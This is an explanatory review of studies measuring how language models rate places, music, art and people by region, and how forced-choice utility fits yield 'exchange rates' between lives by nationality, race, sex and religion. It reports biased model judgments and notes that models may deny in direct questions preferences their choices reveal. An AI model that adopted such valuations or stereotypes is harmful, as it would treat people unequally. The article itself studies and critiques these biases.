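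Manvi and colleagues first checked whether such ratings agree with real data. They had the models rate 2,000 locations on six topics with known values, including infant mortality, temperature and the brightness of lights at night. A rating of 9.5 has no unit, so they compared only the order of the places. They used Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if the ratings and the data put the places in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the six topics, and Llama 2 70B, generally the weakest model, scored between 0.41 and 0.68. Some errors were systematic, such as ranking places in Africa and India too low for population density.

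So the models' ratings aren't arbitrary, but that doesn't make their opinions sound. A model can correctly identify which places are hot without having any basis for saying where people are moral.

The models rated the average resident of each place on likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. As a control, they also rated things that hardly vary with location, such as body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the sun. Their ratings agreed a good deal on the personal traits but little on the controls. Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East got low ratings on the personal traits, while North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia got high ones. The pattern also appears within the San Francisco Bay Area, where GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the residents of Oakland as less intelligent than those of Palo Alto, which is much wealthier.

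The appendix to *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* reports a small test of whether ordinary advice follows the ratings. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes, with ten attempts per question. It chose Africa in all 30 attempts for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and in none of the 50 attempts for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. But it chose Africa three times out of ten for meeting kind people. With so few attempts, that difference may be chance, or the answer may depend on the choice of adjective.

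### The bias score

No correct answer exists for these traits, so Manvi and colleagues take as their ideal a model that rates every place the same, rates places at random, or refuses. Their bias score measures how far a model departs from that:

$$B_y(x)=\rho(x,y)\cdot \mathrm{MAD}(x)\cdot a^2,\qquad \mathrm{MAD}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-\bar{x}|.$$

Here $x$ is the list of the model's $n$ ratings, $\bar{x}$ is their mean, and $y$ is the infant survival rate in the same places, which serves as a proxy for living conditions. MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of a rating from the model's own mean. The last factor, $a$, is the share of questions that the model answered. A positive score means that the model favours better-off places. For intelligence, the figures were:

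| Model | $\rho$ with infant survival | MAD | Answer rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini Pro's score is $0.67\times0.81\times1^2\approx0.54$. Mixtral would have scored 0.42 if it had answered every question, but it refused a third of them, and squaring the answer rate cuts its score by more than half. Gemini Pro also had the highest average bias score across all five traits, at 0.54, and Llama 2 had the lowest, at 0.09.

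Because the score multiplies three factors, one small factor can make a model look neutral. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.01 comes mostly from the tiny spread of its ratings. Before a model prints a rating, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the researchers also calculated the average rating that those probabilities imply. When they used these averages instead of the printed ratings, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with infant survival rose from 0.22 to 0.59. The model did rank the places, but the differences were mostly too small to appear in its printed answers. The score also detects only bias related to the variable chosen as $y$, so very low ratings for a single rich country would barely change it.

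*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same 2,000 locations with newer models. Six of these were decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and two were ordinary language models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. All six decision models rated the residents of poorer places lower on all five traits. On intelligence, the bias scores (with the sign changed to match the table) were 0.50 for Qwen3.8 and 0.73 for Gemma 4, which is higher than any model scored in 2024. The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Wongso and colleagues averaged over the probabilities, whereas the scores in the table come from printed ratings. But averaging would raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.33 to about 0.39, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain Gemma 4's result. On attractiveness, Gemma 4 was almost neutral.

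OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one of the six decision models, scored only 0.05 on intelligence because it rated almost every location about 5.0. In a follow-up with 500 locations, its ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.10 points. Locations with higher infant mortality still tended to rank lower, with a correlation of −0.48 when the prompt gave only coordinates and −0.62 when it gave only place names. The −0.62 correlation is as strong as GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation with infant survival in 2024. The pattern persisted when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, but not always when they reversed the scale so that 0.0 was the highest mark. On the reversed scale, the correlation disappeared with place names, and the model refused 61% of the questions with coordinates.

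How much a hidden ranking matters depends on how the ratings are used. A person who sees every town rated 5.0 learns nothing insulting about any of them, but software that sorts the towns by their unrounded ratings reproduces the whole ranking.

### Kruspe's two experiments

Kruspe replaced the locations with countries and the personal traits with six aspects of a country's music: agreeableness, successfulness, creativity, global influence, tradition and complexity. Kruspe prompted ChatGPT-4 in English, Spanish and Chinese, and Mixtral in English and French. The country names stayed in English. Kruspe ran each combination three times.

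Western countries kept their lead on almost every aspect, with South America ahead of Asia and Africa. The exception was tradition, where India tended to do better and Mixtral also gave higher ratings to African countries, mainly French-speaking ones. Kruspe suggests that more of the training data on these countries came from writing about folk and "world" music, which the models may associate with the word "tradition". This exception means that the models weren't simply giving each country the same general rating whatever the question.

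The other experiment asked for the "Top 100" singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then for the country of origin of each. Kruspe counted how often each country appeared. Western countries' lead was largest for singers and bands. The lists of solo musicians and instrumentalists were somewhat more varied. The lists of composers leaned towards Europe but included a surprising number of Americans, some of them perhaps little known elsewhere.

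The language of the prompt made little difference in either experiment. Spanish prompts slightly favoured Spain and South America. Chinese prompts put a few more Chinese names in the lists, but in the ratings they favoured the United States and India rather than China. Kruspe presents the results as coloured maps. With only three runs per combination, effects this small could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that both experiments may measure fame rather than merit. A request for the "Top 100" singers is at least partly a request for the most famous ones, and Kruspe accepts that users may expect the answers they get. Two of the six rated aspects, successfulness and global influence, are also nearly matters of fact. American music has had more influence around the world than Danish music, so a model that scores it higher on influence is right. The Western lead on agreeableness and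 creativity is better evidence of a value judgment, but even that may come from the quantity of text in each language. English makes up about 46% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, while Russian, the next language, makes up 6%.

Kruspe's experiments include no measurable topics and no controls like the solar neutrinos, so they can't show how much a country's score depends on the amount written about it. The ratings of residents have a similar weakness. The places with the highest infant survival are generally also the ones English-language websites cover best, so a correlation with infant survival can't distinguish a low opinion of poor places from a lack of information about them.

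Kruspe considers the rating task ill-posed, but she thinks the answers reveal judgments the models have learned, and that these may also shape the "Top 100" lists. The same training text could just as well produce both the judgments and the lists. She doubts that anyone can remove these judgments, because they are implicit in the training data, and suggests making them visible to users instead. She presented the work at a workshop in November 2024, so both models are now old. She also used public web interfaces, which may filter or change a model's answers.

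### What normalised scores leave out

Before drawing her maps, Kruspe normalised the ratings for each aspect, using their mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. In the usual form of this calculation, a rating $x$ becomes

$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}.$$

Suppose that two models rate the music of three countries as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Country | Model A, rating | Model A, normalised | Model B, rating | Model B, normalised |
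|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 9.2 | 1.22 | 8.0 | 1.22 |
| Peru | 9.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Ghana | 8.8 | −1.22 | 2.0 | −1.22 |

Model A's ratings have a mean of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 0.163, and Model B's have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.449. Their normalised scores are identical, even though Model A rates all three countries very highly and Model B rates Ghana very low. Normalising removes both the absolute level of the ratings and the size of the gaps between them. The gap between Denmark and Ghana is 0.4 points for Model A and 6 points for Model B. GPT-6 Luna's actual ratings of intelligence resemble Model A's, and on a normalised map they could look as uneven as those of a model that used the whole scale. Kruspe's maps show which countries her models rated higher, but not whether the models rated African music as bad or only slightly less good.

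Raw scores from different models aren't safe to compare, because some models mark more generously than others. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) had six models score poems that they had written in the style of the Tang dynasty. Mistral, GLM and Baichuan generally gave higher marks than DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen, whichever model had written the poem. Scores also vary with language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had models grade identical content in different languages, and the Hindi and Hebrew versions got the highest marks while the Italian, French and Spanish versions were near the bottom. If a country's score rises when the prompt changes from French to Hindi, the increase may therefore be unrelated to the country.

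A compromise is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which removes a general tendency towards high scores but keeps the gaps between scores at their original size. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, subtracting each language's mean score. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an adviser and give scores out of ten, in six languages, to universities, travel destinations and cities to move to. The models tended to favour a country when the prompt was in its own language. GPT-4 scored Chinese options about half a point higher when prompted in Chinese than on average across the six languages, but showed almost no such effect for US options in English.

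This seems to conflict with Kruspe's finding that the language of the prompt hardly matters. Her country names stayed in English, which may have weakened any effect, and a half-point difference could be hard to see on a map of normalised scores. Liu and colleagues also asked for written reasons with each rating, which raised GPT-3.5's preference for China when prompted in Chinese from 0.19 points to 0.68.

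### Ratings of people by newer models

The most thorough recent rating study, *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers only China. It asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the residents of the country's 34 provinces and other top-level regions on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the traits concerned warmth, such as friendliness, and four concerned competence, such as intelligence. The study averaged five repeats of each rating, so its results are less likely to be due to chance than those from Kruspe's three runs.

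For every model and trait, the highest-rated region scored at least one point above the lowest, and for ambition the gap reached three points in two models. The models ranked the regions similarly, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.80 to 0.94 for competence and from 0.59 to 0.87 for warmth. Richer regions of China tended to get higher ratings for competence but slightly lower ones for warmth, and most models reproduced the familiar human stereotype that people are either capable or kind. In the worldwide ratings, by contrast, poorer places also scored lower on likability.

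Claude Sonnet 5's ratings varied least between regions. But when Di and colleagues made the models choose between two otherwise identical people from different regions, Claude Sonnet 5 was among the models with the strongest preferences. In a forced choice, a gap of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gap of three points, so a model with mild but steady leanings shows strong preferences even though its ratings differ little.

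Agreement between models is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites earlier research in which people agreed with one another about national character, but their ratings did not match the measured personalities of the populations. Models that learned from much the same text could easily agree on inaccurate ratings too.

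### Ratings of art, literature and food

Very few studies have had current models rate the art of different cultures. Nobody seems to have repeated Kruspe's music ratings with models from 2025 or 2026, and there seem to be no similar studies of food. For literature, the closest study is the one on Tang-style poems, which covers only one tradition.

Later research on music mostly tests understanding. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) tested audio models with questions about recordings, and they averaged 39.4% correct on Indian music, against roughly 60% on Western and Chinese music. Automatic scorers of musical quality exist, but *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) cites a count in which only 5.7% of the music in research datasets came from non-Western genres. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests understanding. It graded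 the models' critiques, not the paintings, and 13 of the 15 models got higher marks for critiques of Western art than for critiques of Chinese art.

The largest rating study covers visual art, although the model it tests is not a language model. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Developers use it to select training pictures for image generators. The researchers ran it on about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings, 4.93 for Asian art, 4.71 for art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and 4.56 for Islamic art. None of the 6,191 images in the African, Oceanian and ancient American department reached 6, while 483 European paintings did.

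Much of that gap is probably due to the kind of object being rated. European sculpture and decorative arts scored 4.72, almost the same as the African department, and Greek and Roman art came last, at 4.29, despite its prestige in the West. The program seems to give flat, realistic pictures higher scores than photographs of pots and statues. Taylor and colleagues recognise this, and also report that among paintings and photographs, those by Western and Japanese artists scored highest.

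Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, tried to rule out such explanations when comparing male and female artists. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to score 743 works from the same museum on prompts about masterpieces, quality and influence. They found no significant difference between men and women. But the artist's gender and the work's medium, century and shape together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, and they describe their method as too coarse to show that the model is fair.

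The image-rating program's results for individual painters make it hard to treat its scores as a measure of artistic merit. In a second collection, mostly of modern art, Taylor and colleagues found a median score of 7.09 for Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, and 5.51 for Picasso.

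## Forced-choice experiments: rankings of countries and the relative value of lives

A numerical score depends partly on how a model uses the scale. GPT-6 Luna rated the residents of almost every place about 5.0, and some models give higher scores in Hindi than in French. Asking a model to choose between two countries avoids both problems, because it has to pick one, and a tendency to give high scores doesn't affect which one it picks. Forced choices also get answers to questions a model would otherwise refuse.

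A single forced choice doesn't show how much more the model values one option than the other. Researchers try to estimate this by asking many such questions and fitting a utility model, a statistical model that turns the choices into one score per option. This approach has produced much more dramatic results than ratings have, including the widely repeated figure that GPT-4o values one Nigerian life as much as 20 American lives. Such figures depend heavily on the statistical method and on the exact options the model was given.

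### 20.3 million questions about places

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche and colleagues sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. Each question named two places and a quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 qualities ranged from fairly measurable ones, such as having the fastest-growing tech sector, to subjective ones, such as having better bread, better vibes or smellier people. The places were 197 countries (the UN members plus Kosovo, Palestine, Taiwan and Western Sahara), the states of the US and Brazil, 170 British and American cities, and 162 neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

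The study used the small model because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4o and differed from it on only 3% of choices in a pilot. But the pilot used only one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Laws and surveys often provide a fairly clear answer to that question, so the two models might agree less on questions without such clear answers, such as those about bread.

Kerche and colleagues asked the model about every pair of countries twice, with the order reversed, because in early tests it always picked the first country on some questions. A country gained a point for each opponent it beat in both orders and lost a point for each opponent that beat it in both. If the two answers disagreed, neither country's score changed. Each country had 196 opponents, so scores could run from −196 to 196. A country that beat 120 others, lost to 50 and tied with 26 would score 70.

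A score near zero is hard to interpret. A country scores zero if it beats 98 others and loses to 98, or if it ties with all 196. Kerche and colleagues group refusals with ties, so a zero may also mean that the model refused to answer. Ties and refusals were most common on insulting topics, so the rankings that people are most likely to object to are based on the fewest actual choices between countries.

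France ranked first for bread and for artistic people. For smarter people, the top group included every high-income country, as well as China and India. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. The pattern was similar within countries and cities. São Paulo ranked above poorer northern Brazilian states such as Maranhão for intelligence, and in the three cities the model tended to choose whiter or wealthier neighbourhoods as having more beautiful people.

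Poorer countries didn't always lose. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for vibes, and Brazil and Nigeria both did well for music. The Nigerian result seems to conflict with Kruspe's finding that ChatGPT and Mixtral gave African music low ratings. The models and the questions both differ, so it's hard to say why, but a continent can easily have a low average even if one country with internationally famous musicians rates highly.

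Kerche and colleagues found 97% consistency when they repeated a question, but this partly reflects the temperature they chose. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and they set it to 0.1, close to the minimum. The result shows that the model's answer to a fixed question is stable, which is a much weaker claim than that the model would give the same verdict if the question were reworded.

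They also checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Every model they tried, including GPT-4o, failed this test, so they asked about all the pairs instead of inferring some from others. They don't say how often the models failed. There are 1,254,890 ways to choose three countries out of 197, so even a failure rate of 1% would produce about 12,500 inconsistent triples for a single question. A ranking can still be broadly sensible if failures are occasional, but frequent failures would mean that it misrepresents the choices, because no ordering can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

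### Five types of bias, and the evidence for them

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five overlapping types of bias.

| Type | Proposed mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text about them, especially in English | France first, and much of Africa last, for artistic people |
| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its training text, such as "smart Finns" | Chad last for smarter people |
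| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one popular impression | Iran first for poetry, because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats clichés that are too mild for safety training to remove | Costa Rica first for vibes, because of its "pura vida" slogan |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | The US and Israel high for entrepreneurial spirit, because of venture capital |

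All five are plausible, but the study tests none of them. OpenAI keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't count how often Chad or praise for Finns appears in it. Kerche and colleagues could have compared the rankings with public data on income or on the amount of text in each language. They left that for later papers, and a note describes the discussion as "interpretive rather than statistically measured".

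The typology can also account for almost any result. A low rank for a country with little English-language coverage counts as availability bias, while a high rank for such a country, like Iran's for poetry, counts as averaging bias because the model has learned one famous association and little else about the country. Both explanations may be correct, but nobody could have used them to predict which thinly covered countries would rank high.

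At least three of the types could explain the map of smarter people. Chad might rank last because the model's training text says little about it, because that text seldom pairs Chad with words like "genius", or because lists that claim to rank nations by IQ circulate online. If the amount of text determines rank, countries with more coverage should rank higher, even when the coverage is bad. If word pairings determine rank, a country that gets a lot of hostile coverage should rank below an obscure one. A researcher could test these predictions with an open model whose training text is public.

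Post-training is another possible cause. Kerche and colleagues suspect that it produced the refusals, and it could just as well have changed some of the choices. Researchers could separate its effects from those of the pretraining text by comparing the assistant with its base model, but not from the assistant's answers alone.

The University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (January 2026), is less cautious than the study itself. It describes the rankings as mirroring biases in the training data. Showing that a model *amplifies* a bias would require measuring how skewed the data is and finding that the answers are more skewed, but the study measures only the answers. Training data is still the most likely source, since a model has few other sources of information about a country such as Chad. But that conclusion is much weaker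 than the claim that five specific mechanisms produce the rankings, and it doesn't establish the further claim that developers can't correct the result.

### From choices to scores

Counting wins and losses is the simplest way to turn choices into a ranking. Other studies fit a model that also gives the gaps between scores a meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and the probability that it beats option $j$ depends only on the difference in strengths:

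$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

Chess federations use nearly the same formula to rate players, and researchers often convert the strengths to the chess scale, called Elo:

$$E_i=1500+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,s_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_i-E_j)/400}}.$$

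An option that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, since $1/(1+10^{-0.25})\approx1/1.562\approx0.64$. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

Bradley–Terry and the win-and-loss count would put the countries in the same order if every country met every other equally often and the language model never refused. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry ranks the countries by their total number of wins, and the score that Kerche and colleagues use is that total (out of 392) minus 196. Bradley–Terry's advantages are that it can handle missing pairs and that it predicts how often one option will beat another.

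Bradley–Terry predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose a language model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The best-fitting strengths are equal, so Bradley–Terry predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, even though the answers never vary. A predicted win rate of 64% can also mislead. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, it will pick one of the two countries 100% of the time, and the 64% reflects how the two countries did against all the others, not hesitation between them.

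The Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats the value of an option as varying from one occasion to the next. Each option $x$ has a utility that follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. On each occasion, the option with the higher utility wins. If the two utilities vary independently, then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

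where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If the means differ by 0.5 and both variances are 1, the result is $\Phi(0.354)\approx0.64$. If both variances are 0.1, the same difference in means gives $\Phi(1.118)\approx0.87$. So a utility gap is hard to interpret without the spread.

### Whether the choices are coherent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models have values in any meaningful sense or just repeat scattered opinions. Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and fitted Thurstone models to the choices that 23 language models made between them.

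The prompt says that two options describe observations about the world, then asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only "A" or "B". It answered each pair 20 times, ten with the options in each order. The utilities were fitted using only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. An algorithm selected mainly pairs whose estimated utilities were close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far.

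Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the fitted utilities could predict the model's answers to other pairs. For GPT-4o, the predictions were correct 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Cycles that break transitivity became rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1% for the largest. Models' accuracy on a general-knowledge exam correlated with how well the utilities fitted their answers, at about 0.76. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

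This is good evidence that the answers aren't random. It also doesn't conflict with the failed transitivity that Kerche and colleagues found, since a cycle rate of 1% still leaves thousands of cycles among 197 countries. Coherence is weaker evidence that the models have "value systems", as Mazeika and colleagues put it. A list that includes both an asteroid strike and a free kayak contains many pairs that nearly everyone would answer the same way. A more capable model predicts better what people want, so its answers to such a list would be more coherent whether or not it had acquired values of its own. Accuracy could also be high across the whole list but low on close comparisons, and comparisons between lives in different countries are presumably among the closest.

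Some models also tend to choose an option by its position. When GPT-4o has no firm preference, it often answers "A" whichever option is there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow it to say so. In their example, GPT-4o is offered $3,000 or a car and picks whichever comes first. It picks the money in both positions when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both when the sum is $1,000.

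Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which makes the utilities fit better. They take this as strong evidence for the indifference theory, but averaging would also improve the fit if the position habit merely interfered with close decisions. Both explanations lead to the same correction when estimating utilities.

### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues put quantities into the outcomes. A model might choose between news that ten people from one country have been saved from a terminal illness and news that some other number from another country have. The fitted utilities then gave each country several points, one for each number of people, and the researchers drew a curve through them:

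$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people from country $X$. The slope $a_X$ shows how much utility rises as $N$ grows, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person. The logarithm means that going from 1 to 10 people adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Most curves fitted well, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

An exchange rate is the ratio of two numbers of people at which the curves give equal utility. It is easiest to derive if both countries have the same slope $a$. For Nigeria and the United States,

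$$a\ln N_{\text{US}}+b_{\text{US}}=a\ln N_{\text{NG}}+b_{\text{NG}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{NG}}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{NG}}-b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right).$$

If the slopes differ, the ratio changes with the number of people, so the researchers combine the conversions in both directions into a single rate.

For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The countries, ranked from highest to lowest value per life, were Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Nigerian life had roughly 20 times the utility of an American one. In a similar test of religions, one atheist's life had the same utility as about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

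The exponential can turn a modest gap in utility into a ratio of 20. Suppose that saving one Nigerian has a utility 0.9 higher than saving one American. This gap would be noticeable but not extreme, since GPT-4o's utilities run from about −2 to 2 on a similar test in the paper. With this gap fixed, the ratio depends only on the slope. The values below are invented.

| Slope $a$ | Utility gained by doubling the number saved | Exchange rate for a gap of 0.9 |
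|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 2.7 |

Every row has the same preference between countries but a different sensitivity to the number of people. When the model's choices respond only weakly to that number, it takes a huge number of Americans to offset a small preference for Nigerians, so the exchange rate is very high. A ratio of 20 therefore reflects both a preference between nationalities and an insensitivity to numbers, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributes. People often respond weakly to large numbers of victims too.

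Small errors in the gap grow in the same way. With a slope of 0.3, changing the gap from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the ratio from 20 to 14, and changing it to 1.0 raises the ratio to 28. The order of the countries is much more reliable than the ratios.

The Thurstone model may also be unsuitable here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the slope is 0.3 and every utility has a variance of 1. The formula predicts that a language model will choose to save two Nigerians over one only about 56% of the time. A real language model would surely choose two nearly always. The error comes from assuming that the two utilities vary independently, which can't be right for outcomes that differ only in a number.

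GPT-4o's choices about lives put Nigeria first and the United States last, which is surprising given the ratings. Models from several companies rated the residents of poor places as less intelligent and less moral, and GPT-4o-mini put most of Africa at the bottom for smartness. GPT-4o may have learned that people in poorer countries need help more, or post-training may have pushed it away from answers that seem to favour rich Westerners. Either way, a model's judgments of Nigeria depend on the question, even when the questions are well designed.

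### Race, sex and the choice of label

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and other categories. The largest differences concerned race. In the exchange rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person from terminal illness was worth one eighth as much as saving a black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. For GPT-5, the other groups were worth nearly the same as each other, and white people were worth about one twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's, so the pattern isn't limited to one company or to American companies.

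Differences by sex were smaller and favoured women. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied that a man's life was worth about two thirds of a woman's. GPT-5 Mini had the widest gap that Arctotherium highlighted, at more than four to one.

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model to value lives roughly equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium believes that xAI did this on purpose, mainly because the result resembles Musk's stated views, but has no direct evidence from the model's training. The result may also have a statistical explanation, because a rate close to one can mean either that the model has little preference between the groups or that its choices respond strongly to the number of people. The rate alone can't distinguish the two.

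Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in the test and valued them more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from last, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so the rankings cannot reflect a stable view of those people's worth.

A simpler explanation is that the model responds to the tone of the label. "Undocumented" usually appears in sympathetic writing and "illegal alien" in hostile writing. Tone could also explain at least part of the results for racial categories, since the blunt label "whites" appears in different kinds of text from "South Asians". If so, using another name for the same group should change its exchange rate considerably, which researchers could easily test.

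### What the model was choosing between

The most detailed criticism of *Utility Engineering* came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a long online exchange with Mantas Mazeika, the first author. Nostalgebraist mainly objects to the prompt, which presents each option as an observation and has the model choose which implied state of the world is better. The model is therefore choosing the more welcome piece of news, not deciding whom to save. Olli Järviniemi also argued that the paper's framing was misleading.

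The difference matters because news carries information about everything else. Nostalgebraist's example is malaria. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has survived it is good news. Hearing that someone in the United States has survived it is more worrying, since malaria is very rare there and the case could be part of an outbreak. Someone could reasonably prefer the Nigerian news while thinking the two lives equally valuable. In symbols, the value of a piece of news is

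$$v+\big(E[W\mid\text{news}]-E[W]\big),$$

where $v$ is the value of the life saved and $W$ is the value of the rest of the world. Two pieces of news can have the same $v$ and still differ in the second part.

Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately designed the prompt so that the model would compare states of the world against an assumed background. They had worried that the quality of healthcare in each country might affect the answers, so they added "who would otherwise die", and the utilities hardly changed. He accepted that the paper should have been clearer that the two options don't exclude each other. When a model picks the Nigerians, it isn't told that the Americans will die.

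nostalgebraist seems right about the interpretation. The paper says that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones, but no question offered it a trade. Mazeika and colleagues kept that phrase in the later version, published at the NeurIPS conference, though they acknowledge part of the problem in a new section on limitations. Each model may assume a different background, they write, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured would put little value on news of a cure. They report seeing little distortion from this in practice.

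The news effect may explain some of the difference between countries, but probably not the whole pattern. Terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common in rich countries, so an American case shouldn't be alarming news. It is also hard to see what bad news about the world would make a Christian's recovery worth a tenth of an atheist's. The gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" seems to be a reaction to the wording, however the question is read.

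Nostalgebraist also doubted the precision of the estimates. In repeat runs, the fitted utility of receiving $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of receiving $800,000, although the model would almost certainly not prefer the smaller amount if asked directly. On one question about money or a human life, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the money in some sessions and picked the life about 90% of the time in others. Mazeika found that it picked the life more than 95% of the time on the same question, and said that the exchange rates were nearly identical across the team's own runs. The exchange rates could be stable even if answers to single questions vary, since errors in single comparisons may cancel out over thousands of them.

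A third dispute is whether a model's answers to a questionnaire can show what it would do. The paper also reports answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and finds that larger models more often name the painting with the highest utility. Mazeika counts such answers as actions. Nostalgebraist objects that no painting is in danger and that the question plainly reads like a quiz. Settling this requires tests in which the model is doing some other job, rather than more questions of the same kind.

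Mazeika conceded that the exchange rates move much closer to one when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He compared the two sets of results to intuitive and deliberate thinking in people, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. The NeurIPS version doesn't include these results, so the size of the change is unknown, and the rates may still differ from one. But his account suggests that a one-letter answer mostly reflects a first association. Software that uses a model for quick classifications might still act on that association, while an assistant that reasons before it answers might not.

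### Country rankings for current models

In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, apply forced choices to newer models. They rank people, companies and countries, and claim clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. The country rankings cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The model chooses which of two countries it "would rather see gaining more influence" and, in a separate question, which it trusts more "to be a force for good in the world". The documentation, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, gives the exact wording and settings.

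These settings differ from those of the two earlier studies in several ways.

| | Kerche and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the choice | Which place has more of a quality | Which state of the world is better | Which country should gain influence, or deserves trust |
| Form of the answer | One place name | One letter | A brief reason, then one letter |
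| Answers per pair | 2 | 20 | 2 for each question |
| Result | Wins minus losses | Thurstone utilities | Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale |

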